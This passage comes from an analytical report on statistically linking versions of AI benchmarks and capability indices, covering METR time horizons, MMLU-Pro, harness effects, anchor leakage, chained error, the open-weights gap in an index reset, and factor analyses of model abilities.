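If b = 1, every model's transformed score shifts by a. With time horizons on a base-2 logarithmic scale and a = 1, every horizon doubles (10 minutes becomes 20 minutes, and 4 hours becomes 8 hours), so the growth rate stays the same. If b = 1.2, each doubling on the old version becomes a 2.3-fold increase on the new one (2^1.2), and the same models appear to have improved faster.

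*Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) shows how to find such a line by matching averages and standard deviations. Suppose one group averages 72 on the old test and 77 on the new one, with standard deviations of 9 and 10. To convert new scores to old ones, the slope is 9/10 and the intercept is 72 − 0.9 × 77 = 2.7. A new score of 67 then becomes 63, and 87 becomes 81. The new test is easier by four points at the lower score and six at the higher, so subtracting the same number from every score would not convert both correctly.

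### Costa's audit of two links

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) used evidence up to 12 August 2026 to examine whether public data can support dated forecasts of AI progress. As part of this audit, Costa tested two links between benchmarks.

The first link uses seven models to connect versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time-horizon suite. Its slope is 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old version corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, with a range of 2.0 to 2.6. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days METR reported for version 1.1. Most of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from the change of version.

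The slope depends heavily on two old models, both versions of GPT-4. Fitting the same kind of line to the seven pairs of horizons that METR (2026) published in January gives a slope of 1.26, but fitting it to the five newer models alone gives 1.03. The newer models' horizons rose by about 23% on average, while those of the two GPT-4 versions fell sharply. Costa checked the result by removing one model at a time and got slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, but that check always keeps at least one GPT-4 version.

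The new suite may therefore have stretched the whole scale, or it may have raised recent models' horizons by a constant factor and separately lowered those of the weakest models. The second explanation is plausible because GPT-4's horizons are in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder, so a small change in success rates can change a horizon a lot. Five models are too few to tell which explanation is right, since the 95% interval for their slope runs from about 0.6 to 1.5.

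The difference between 1.26 and Costa's 1.206 probably comes from the curve-fitting correction that METR (2026) made in March, which lowered recent models' horizons more than older models'. A change in the analysis can alter a link even when the tasks and the models' answers stay the same.

Costa's second link joins MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to its harder successor MMLU-Pro through six models. Here the slope depends on the transformation:

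| Transformation of the scores | Slope of the link |
|---|---|
| Log odds | 0.976 |
| Probit (a similar conversion based on the normal curve) | 1.043 |
| None (raw percentages) | 1.312 |
| Logarithm | 1.984 |

Suppose two models score 80% and 90% on an old test, and a new test lowers every model's log odds by 1. They now score about 60% and 77%. In log odds, the slope of new scores against old ones is exactly 1. In raw percentages, the gap grows from 10 points to 17, a slope of 1.7. In the logarithm of the percentages, the slope is 2.2. Anyone who claims that a new version stretches the differences between models therefore has to specify the scale.

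Log odds are the natural choice under item response theory, and they avoid impossible predictions such as 105%. Costa notes that other transformations also avoid such predictions, so this advantage doesn't prove that log odds are correct. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and demands more reasoning, so Costa treats this link as a stress test of the method rather than as evidence that the two benchmarks measure the same ability.

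### How many shared models a link needs

The standard error of the slope is

SE = s / √Σ(x − m)²

where x is each shared model's transformed old score, m is the average of those scores, and s is the typical distance of the models from the line. The error shrinks as maintainers add models or choose models that are further apart in ability.

Costa's interval for the METR link implies a standard error of about 0.072. With only seven models, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from b = 1 of about 3.5 standard errors, or 0.25. Detecting a departure of 0.10 would require roughly halving the standard error, which takes about four times as many models. Costa estimates that detecting a departure that small would take 31 shared models for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link, if the noise and spread stay the same.

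A 10% departure is large enough to matter. The horizons of METR's seven models span almost six doublings on the old version. Over six doublings, a slope error of 0.1 adds up to 0.6 of a doubling, which changes the ratio between the longest and shortest horizons by a factor of 1.5.

The same calculation shows that the MMLU result in log odds is only limited evidence of a simple shift. Its slope of 0.976 is close to 1, but the interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159. If the true slope were 0.976, a test with these six models would detect the difference from 1 only 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

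Costa used ordinary least squares, which treats the old scores as exact and so tends to make the slope too small. This bias seems minor for METR's suite. On the January figures, Kolen's method of matching standard deviations gives a slope of 1.27, compared with 1.26 from least squares. The small number of models is a bigger problem, but METR may be able to use more. It re-estimated 14 models for version 1.1, and a link through all 14 could detect a departure of about 15% under the same assumptions.

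### What spoils a link

Once a developer retires a model, nobody else can run it on a new version of the benchmark, which limits how many models can link the two versions. Open-weight models remain available, but none of the 35 in Costa's sample had a METR time horizon.

Changes to agent software are harder to correct for. An agent benchmark measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools, manages its context and controls when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

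If a new harness changed every model's transformed score by the same amount, it would alter only a, and the link would correct for it. But harnesses suit some models better than others. In METR's comparison of its old and new software, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, while the other three models showed no significant difference.

New grading rules can have similarly uneven effects. In WorkBench, corrections to wording or answers affected 56 tasks (8%). Fixes to the underlying data and a rule that stopped penalising agents for doing steps in a different order raised the share of affected tasks to about 14%. An agent that already worked in the expected order would gain nothing from the new rule.

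An agent benchmark can also change without a new version. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Twelve of them developed problems after release because the software they depended on changed. Scores on the same version at launch and a year later may therefore not be comparable. This is a reason to run the old and new versions at the same time when linking them.

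Leaked anchor items make newer models look more able, so they bias a link in one direction. In the first section's example, one leaked item out of three inflated the newer models' estimated ability by a full unit. Using the median shift instead of the average would have avoided this error.

Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, use this idea for Duolingo's English test. They make a provisional link, remove the 10% of anchor items that fit it worst, and repeat up to five times. Their final calculation also gives outlying items less influence. These methods work if only a minority of anchors have changed. If every anchor leaked and became easier by the same amount, none would stand out, and the link would be wrong by that amount.

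Even if no anchor items have leaked, they can give a misleading comparison when their mix of content differs from the full test's. In an example of Kolen's, one group solves 70% of one type of item and 80% of another, while a second group solves 80% and 70%. On a test with equal numbers of each type, both groups score 75%. If three quarters of the anchor items are of the first type, the groups score 72.5% and 77.5% on the anchors, so the second group wrongly looks stronger. The anchors for a benchmark that is half coding and half mathematics should therefore be split the same way.

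Anchors also need to cover the full range of difficulty. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that an anchor set estimates a model's ability poorly if that ability is outside the range of the models used to calibrate the set, because few anchors are near its level. The next generation of models will often be outside that range.

### How error accumulates over a chain

A benchmark that changes often needs a chain of links. If their errors are independent, some cancel out, and the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. Five links with a 3% error each give

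√(5 × 3²) = √45 = 6.7%

If Artificial Analysis had linked all fourteen entries in the Intelligence Index's version history with the same 3% error at each step, the 13 links would have a combined error of 10.8%.

Errors in the same direction build up much faster than random ones. If leaked anchors inflated the newer scores by 3% at every link, the scores would be inflated by 16% after five links (1.03⁵ = 1.159). Kolen warns that systematic errors like these also accumulate, and are much harder to estimate than random errors.

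Human testing programmes have met this problem. Guo (2010), in *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings*, found that the accumulated error can become large enough to matter compared with the ordinary measurement error in a score. Guo derived a formula for tracking it from summary statistics that testing programmes already have. *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, a study of 44 SAT administrations, found more drift in conversions that relied on a single link at each step and recommended using several. If a maintainer averaged two independent links at each step, a 3% error per step would fall to 2.1%, and the total error over five steps would be 4.7%. The maintainer could also compare the two links to find faults that would go unnoticed with only one.

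Maintainers have to link each version to the next while the two still overlap in difficulty, and accept that some linking error will accumulate. Linking the newest version directly to the first would avoid this, but after several generations hardly any model would score well above zero on the new version and well below 100% on the old one.

### Tests of anchor-based calibration

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on AI models. The researchers added datasets to a suite one at a time, using fixed-parameter calibration to hold the values of earlier anchor questions constant. At each step, they predicted models' full scores on the new dataset from a small set of anchor questions. One experiment used 395 models and six datasets, and another used 428 models and MMLU's 57 subjects.

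With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by two to three percentage points on average, and the error didn't grow noticeably as the chain got longer. Re-estimating everything at every step was no more accurate. Errors were much larger when the anchors were the questions with the highest discrimination, because those questions were bunched together. On the six-dataset suite, results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at about 100, although 25 were enough for MMLU.

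This is good evidence that the method works when models and datasets are plentiful, but weaker evidence that it works for the strongest models, because the researchers added the datasets in random order. Real benchmark series get harder as models improve, so the old anchors become too easy for the newest models. Accurately predicting scores on a new dataset also doesn't show that an ability estimate from several versions ago still means the same thing.

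Jiang and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. They generated artificial results under 18,000 conditions, based on six widely used benchmarks, and compared four ways of fitting item response models. The traditional methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or when the AI models' abilities were far from normally distributed, as they are when most cluster at one level.

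Linking can be very accurate with enough data. Jewsbury and colleagues linked four quarterly calibrations of the Duolingo test, each with hundreds of thousands of test-takers, and compared the result with a single analysis of all the data. The two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.998. AI researchers don't have that many models, but they do have thousands of open ones for ordinary question sets. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used between 3,467 and 4,680 models per benchmark to link separate groups of questions within each benchmark. Models are scarcer at the frontier and on agent tasks, where Costa found only seven shared models.

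### Designing a sound link

PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, is a useful template. According to the OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices*, 74 of the 234 mathematics items (32%) in the 2022 survey came from earlier surveys. That exceeds Cook and Eignor's rule of thumb that anchors, the items shared between versions, should make up at least a fifth of a test. The analysts first fixed the old items' difficulties and slopes at their 2018 values, then checked whether those values still fitted the data and re-estimated some that didn't.

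An AI benchmark needs anchor models as well as anchor items, and maintainers should choose both to cover the whole range of scores. About 25 to 30 models from several developers would meet Costa's estimate. Several should be open-weight, so that researchers can rerun them on later versions. Maintainers should run each model on both versions in the same period, with the same harness and graders, and test any new harness or grader separately. They should keep the anchor items secret even after retiring the old version, because those items are still used for measurement.

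*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) calls such paired runs "bridge evaluations" and proposes that maintainers can present the versions as a linked series if scores shift by a roughly uniform amount and the ranking stays stable. After Terminal-Bench was repaired, the rankings of 19 agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1 had a correlation of 0.958, but individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and some agents moved three places. A bridge between these versions therefore supports comparisons between strong and weak agents, but may not support comparisons between agents with similar scores.

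Maintainers should also publish the conversion's uncertainty. The OECD reports this as a "link error" in score points and includes it when testing whether results have changed. OECD analysts treat changes in method the same way, adding uncertainty to the comparison instead of recalculating old results. Suppose an old model scores 60 after conversion and a new one scores 66, each with a standard error of 2. Without a link error, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8, and the six-point gap is statistically significant. With a link error of 2, the standard error rises to √(2² + 2² + 2²) = 3.5, and the gap is no longer significant. More test items would reduce the errors in the two scores but not the error in a conversion that the maintainer has already set.

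A scale fixed by a small set of trusted anchors depends heavily on their quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a price index for AI services, sets its scale with ten anchor benchmarks and 480 models before adding other tests. This prevents newer benchmarks with few results from distorting the scale, but according to the paper, any defects in the anchors "propagate by construction". Maintainers can check for these defects by leaving a few shared models out of the calculation and testing how well the link predicts their scores.

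### The cost of a link

Linking versions of a question-and-answer benchmark takes little compute. Running 25 models on 100 anchor questions takes 2,500 answers. Fully linking a suite like METR's version 1.1, with 228 tasks and six attempts at each, would take the same 25 models 34,200 runs on the new version alone, many of them hours long. Using a fifth of the tasks would cut that to about 6,900 runs, but each model's score would be noisier, so the link would be less precise.

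That expense is hard to justify for a leaderboard that buyers use to compare this month's models. It is much easier to justify if forecasts or regulations depend on the series, because an error in the slope could change a forecast date or move a model across a legal threshold.

Maintainers who can't afford to link two versions of a benchmark now can still preserve the old version so that they can link them later. Each release of *OSWorld 2.0* has a manifest that records the exact tasks, code, websites and system images, and corrections go into a new release without altering the old one. This preserves the test but not the closed models tested on it. If developers withdraw those models before the versions are linked, the maintainer will have to rely on open-weight models alone.

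## Whether a comparable scale can register new capabilities

A precise link between two versions of a test doesn't show whether they measure the same abilities. Continuous scales such as the ECI rest on the assumption that new benchmarks measure more of the same ability as the old ones. Ho and colleagues concede that a single number can't fully capture what models can do, and say they used one mainly for simplicity. Maintainers who re-norm a test with new content don't need this assumption, but each reset may change the mix of abilities that the score reflects.

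Suppose models have two abilities, answering questions and carrying out long projects, and an index is a weighted average of the two.

| Model | Questions | Projects | Index with 20% projects | Index with 60% projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 72 | 56 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 69 | 67 |
| C | 75 | 45 | 69 | 57 |

Model A leads B as long as projects make up less than 29% of the index; above that share, B leads. Models B and C tie at 69 on the first index but are ten points apart on the second, so no formula could correctly convert both models' first-index scores into second-index scores. Running more models or adding more questions wouldn't solve this, because the first-index score lacks the information needed to tell B and C apart.

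A continuous scale also has to combine the two abilities, and the weight each gets depends on how saturated the benchmarks are. Suppose eight old benchmarks test question answering and two new ones test projects, all with a slope of 0.10 and the same noise. A new model's results imply a capability of 150 on the old benchmarks and 160 on the new ones. If it scores 50% on all ten, a method like Epoch's puts it at about 152. If it instead scores 95% on the old ones because they are nearly saturated, they count for less, and the estimate is about 156. The scale does register the new ability, but as old benchmarks saturate, scores at the top depend more on projects, without any version number to mark the change.

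### The open-weights gap in version 5

Artificial Analysis has reset its Intelligence Index many times, and score changes across a reset are hard to interpret. It reported that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. New content, private questions, a stretched scale or a change in the models compared could each have widened the gap, even if open-weight models did not fall behind.

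The published scores and weights allow a rough breakdown of the 12 points.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | At least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
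| The other five tests | 50% | | | About 1 point at most |

The four named tests were new or heavily revised in version 5. They make up half of the Index but account for about 11 points of the 12-point gap. An index of only the other five tests would show a gap of roughly 2 points or less, similar to the gap in version 4.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best score of any model on one of those five, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The breakdown is approximate because the scores are rounded, but it strongly suggests that the new content widened the gap.

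Whether the questions are private seems to matter less here. Artificial Analysis doesn't class Terminal-Bench-Science or HLE-Diamond as private, yet the two models are furthest apart on them. Three of the five tests that together show little gap are private. Privacy may still matter in general. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. But private benchmarks may also test different skills, and developers have had little time to train for a new public test.

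A stretched scale explains at most part of the change. Between the same two versions, the gap between the lowest and highest effort settings grew by a factor of 1.45 for one model and 2 for another. The same stretch would turn a 3-point gap into one of 4.4 to 6 points, leaving at least half of the 12 points unexplained.

The comparison may also involve different models. Artificial Analysis didn't say which two models produced the 3-point gap, and it counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open although the developer hadn't yet released the weights. Among models with released weights, the best score was 32, which makes the gap 26 points. Counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open narrows the gap by 14 points, more than the reported difference between versions.

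Artificial Analysis could remove this last uncertainty by publishing the same two models' scores on both versions. Even then, the new tests might be measuring a different ability, or they might be revealing a difference that saturated tests had hidden. Running older pairs of open and closed models on the new tests would help distinguish these explanations. If the older open models are just as far behind, the gap isn't new and the previous tests failed to show it.

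### When the ranking survives but the distances don't

A change of tests can alter conclusions even if it leaves the ranking of models alone. *The Price of Intelligence* estimates how fast AI prices have fallen for a given level of capability, using the equation

log price = month effect + β × capability

The month effects show how prices change at constant capability, and β is how much more buyers pay for each extra unit of capability. The study flagged six of the ten anchor benchmarks behind its capability scale because they behaved differently for models released in different years. Contamination could cause this, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

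Dropping the six benchmarks hardly changed the order of the 496 models compared, and the capability scores with and without those benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.998. But dropping them reduced the estimated fall in prices by an amount that depended on how the study handled uncertainty about capability.

| Treatment of uncertainty | Annual fall, all ten anchors | Annual fall, flagged six removed | Difference (95% interval) |
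|---|---|---|---|
| Treat each capability estimate as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Use 20 plausible values for each model | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

The falls are in log units, so a fall of 0.89 means prices dropped by 59% a year, and a fall of 0.38 means they dropped by 32%. Under the third treatment, which the study had chosen in advance, the difference could be due to chance. Prices fell under all six combinations, so the direction of the trend is better supported than its size.

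The average capability of the models on sale rose by about the same amount with or without the six flagged benchmarks, but β changed more. With all ten anchors and capability estimates treated as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost 2.7 times as much. Without the six, it cost 1.6 times as much. Removing them changed the distances between models, so the same rise in capability corresponded to a smaller price increase in the calculation.

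Rank correlation can't detect this, because it ignores distances. Any function g that always rises keeps models in the same order, but only a straight line keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between them:

g(C) = a + bC, with b > 0

Suppose the best scores in three successive years are 100, 110 and 120 on one scale, and 100, 104 and 120 on another. The rank correlation between the scales is exactly 1, but the yearly gain stays at 10 points on the first scale and rises from 4 to 16 points on the second.

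The order of models' scores is enough to tell which model is best, or whether a new model has passed an old one. Measuring rates of progress and returns to scale also requires reliable distances between scores, as *General capability* argues. For example, the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 depends on an ECI point representing the same gain throughout the scale.

The gap between two models can be measured in months with or without knowing the distance between them on the scale. To find when a closed model first matched today's best open model, a researcher needs only the order of the models and their release dates. Dividing a gap in points by the rate of progress also requires distances. Ho and colleagues did this for the ten best models, which were within about 0.2 units of each other. At 0.55 units a year, that is a little over four months.

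The two methods can give different answers. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open models had been behind by an average of 8 ECI points and four months since January. Its trend for reasoning models is 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would be about seven months.

Forecasts are even more vulnerable, because they extrapolate the distances beyond the data. Ho and colleagues projected that the best models would gain 1.65 units in three years, and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028. The conversion is exponential, so if the gain were 10% smaller, the forecast would fall to about nine weeks.

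### How many abilities benchmarks measure

One scale would be enough if all abilities rose together. Researchers test this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying abilities, called factors, that could explain why models' scores on different tests rise and fall together. A single factor usually explains most of the differences in models' scores on capability tests.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure was 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with a typical 40% to 60% for general intelligence in people. The same paper found almost no correlation between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, but this is weak evidence of an exception to the pattern because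 the paper required only five models with scores on both tests in each pair.

Studies differ on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier analyses. One found a single general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation, and the other found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Because these three were correlated, a general scale would still capture much of what they share. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise used correlated skills, four in this case, to model benchmark scores.

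Epoch AI's own data are consistent with a second ability. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component captured about half of the variation. A second, borderline component favoured computer-based tasks over vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main component. Either one underlying ability drives performance on many tasks, or developers work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all.

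An example shows why benchmark scores alone can't settle this. Suppose two unrelated abilities improve over time because developers invest in both. If the shared trend accounts for 90% of the variation in each, their correlation across all models is 0.9, and one component explains 95% of the total variation. Among models released in the same month, though, the correlation could be zero, in which case no single component would explain more than half of the variation.

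Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. It warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures, because models released years apart fall in much the same order on almost any test. A dominant factor is therefore good evidence that one scale has summarised past models well, but much weaker evidence that the scale will capture an ability developers start working on next year. Epoch suggests checking whether an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark correlates with general capability, but outsiders can't easily tell which tests are unusual because they don't know what developers have included in training.

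The results also depend on which tests researchers include. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a method that the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, fits a multidimensional version of item response theory. In a common form of this model, the log odds of a correct answer are

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ show how much the question depends on each, and d sets its difficulty. Ai2 used results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. Repeated analyses found the same two main abilities, safety and general reasoning. Six of the benchmarks tested reasoning and ten came from a safety suite, so the split partly reflects the choice of benchmarks.

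The question-level results show that a benchmark's name can be misleading about what it measures. BBQ, a social bias test that researchers usually class as a safety benchmark, depended much more on reasoning than on safety. In WildJailbreak, harmful requests mostly measured safety, while harmless requests that models should answer were more closely tied to reasoning. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and gives higher scores to models that fail to provide it, so models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower.

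Safety may not be a single ability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted poorly, while three explained 77%. The three were how strictly models refuse harmful requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

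A scale like the ECI can't represent that trade-off, because Epoch AI's formula gives every benchmark a positive slope, so higher capability always predicts a higher score. This limits what maintainers can add to an index of general capability, though it isn't a fault in such an index. Factor analysis also can't find an ability that none of the tests measures. For example, few benchmarks cover work like METR's tasks requiring judgment.

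### Domain scales, paired indices and retained items

Maintainers can publish separate scales for different domains. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* generally takes benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability from its results in one domain. If a model has a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, it does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used these scales to show the pattern described in its title, which the general score does not reveal, although Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general scores in mathematics.

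These scales show which models are specialised, but not whether AI as a whole has improved more in one domain than another. If all new models became unusually good at mathematics, the general fit would attribute much of the change to the mathematics benchmarks themselves. Each scale also uses fewer results. If the benchmarks are equally informative and their errors are independent, a scale based on 6 benchmarks has three times the standard error of one based on 54.

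Buyers may still prefer a noisier score that matches their work. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for professions such as law, healthcare and finance. These are useful for choosing a product, but changing their tests or weights would make their trends as hard to interpret as those in the Intelligence Index.

Publishing a current index beside a long-run one lets maintainers serve both buyers and people who study trends. Artificial Analysis charts open-weight and proprietary models on both its Intelligence Index and its Progress Index. If the gap between the two groups widens on the Intelligence Index but not on the Progress Index, readers should check whether the tests or weights have changed before concluding that one group has fallen further behind. The two indices aren't independent, because both use the company's own evaluations, and the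 Progress Index still reduces their results to a single measure of ability. NAEP's separate series provide a stronger check because they use different questions.

Maintainers can also keep a small, fixed share of old items in every new version, which lets them see whether models have lost old skills or only the test has changed. The loss of precision is modest. If a fifth of a 1,000-question test consists of old questions that strong models nearly always solve, almost all the information that separates those models comes from the remaining 800. The standard error is then about 12% higher than it would be with 1,000 equally informative new questions (1/√0.8 = 1.12).

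Old items are useful for tracking trends only if they stay in place for several versions. Four tests with a combined weight of 35% carried over unchanged from version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index to version 5, but all four were added only in September, so they can't link version 5 to the models of 2024. Maintainers should report results on old and new items separately, since a combined score would hide differences between the two sets. If models with the same middling score on the old items differ widely on the new ones, the new items probably measure something else. This check works only while the old items remain unsaturated.
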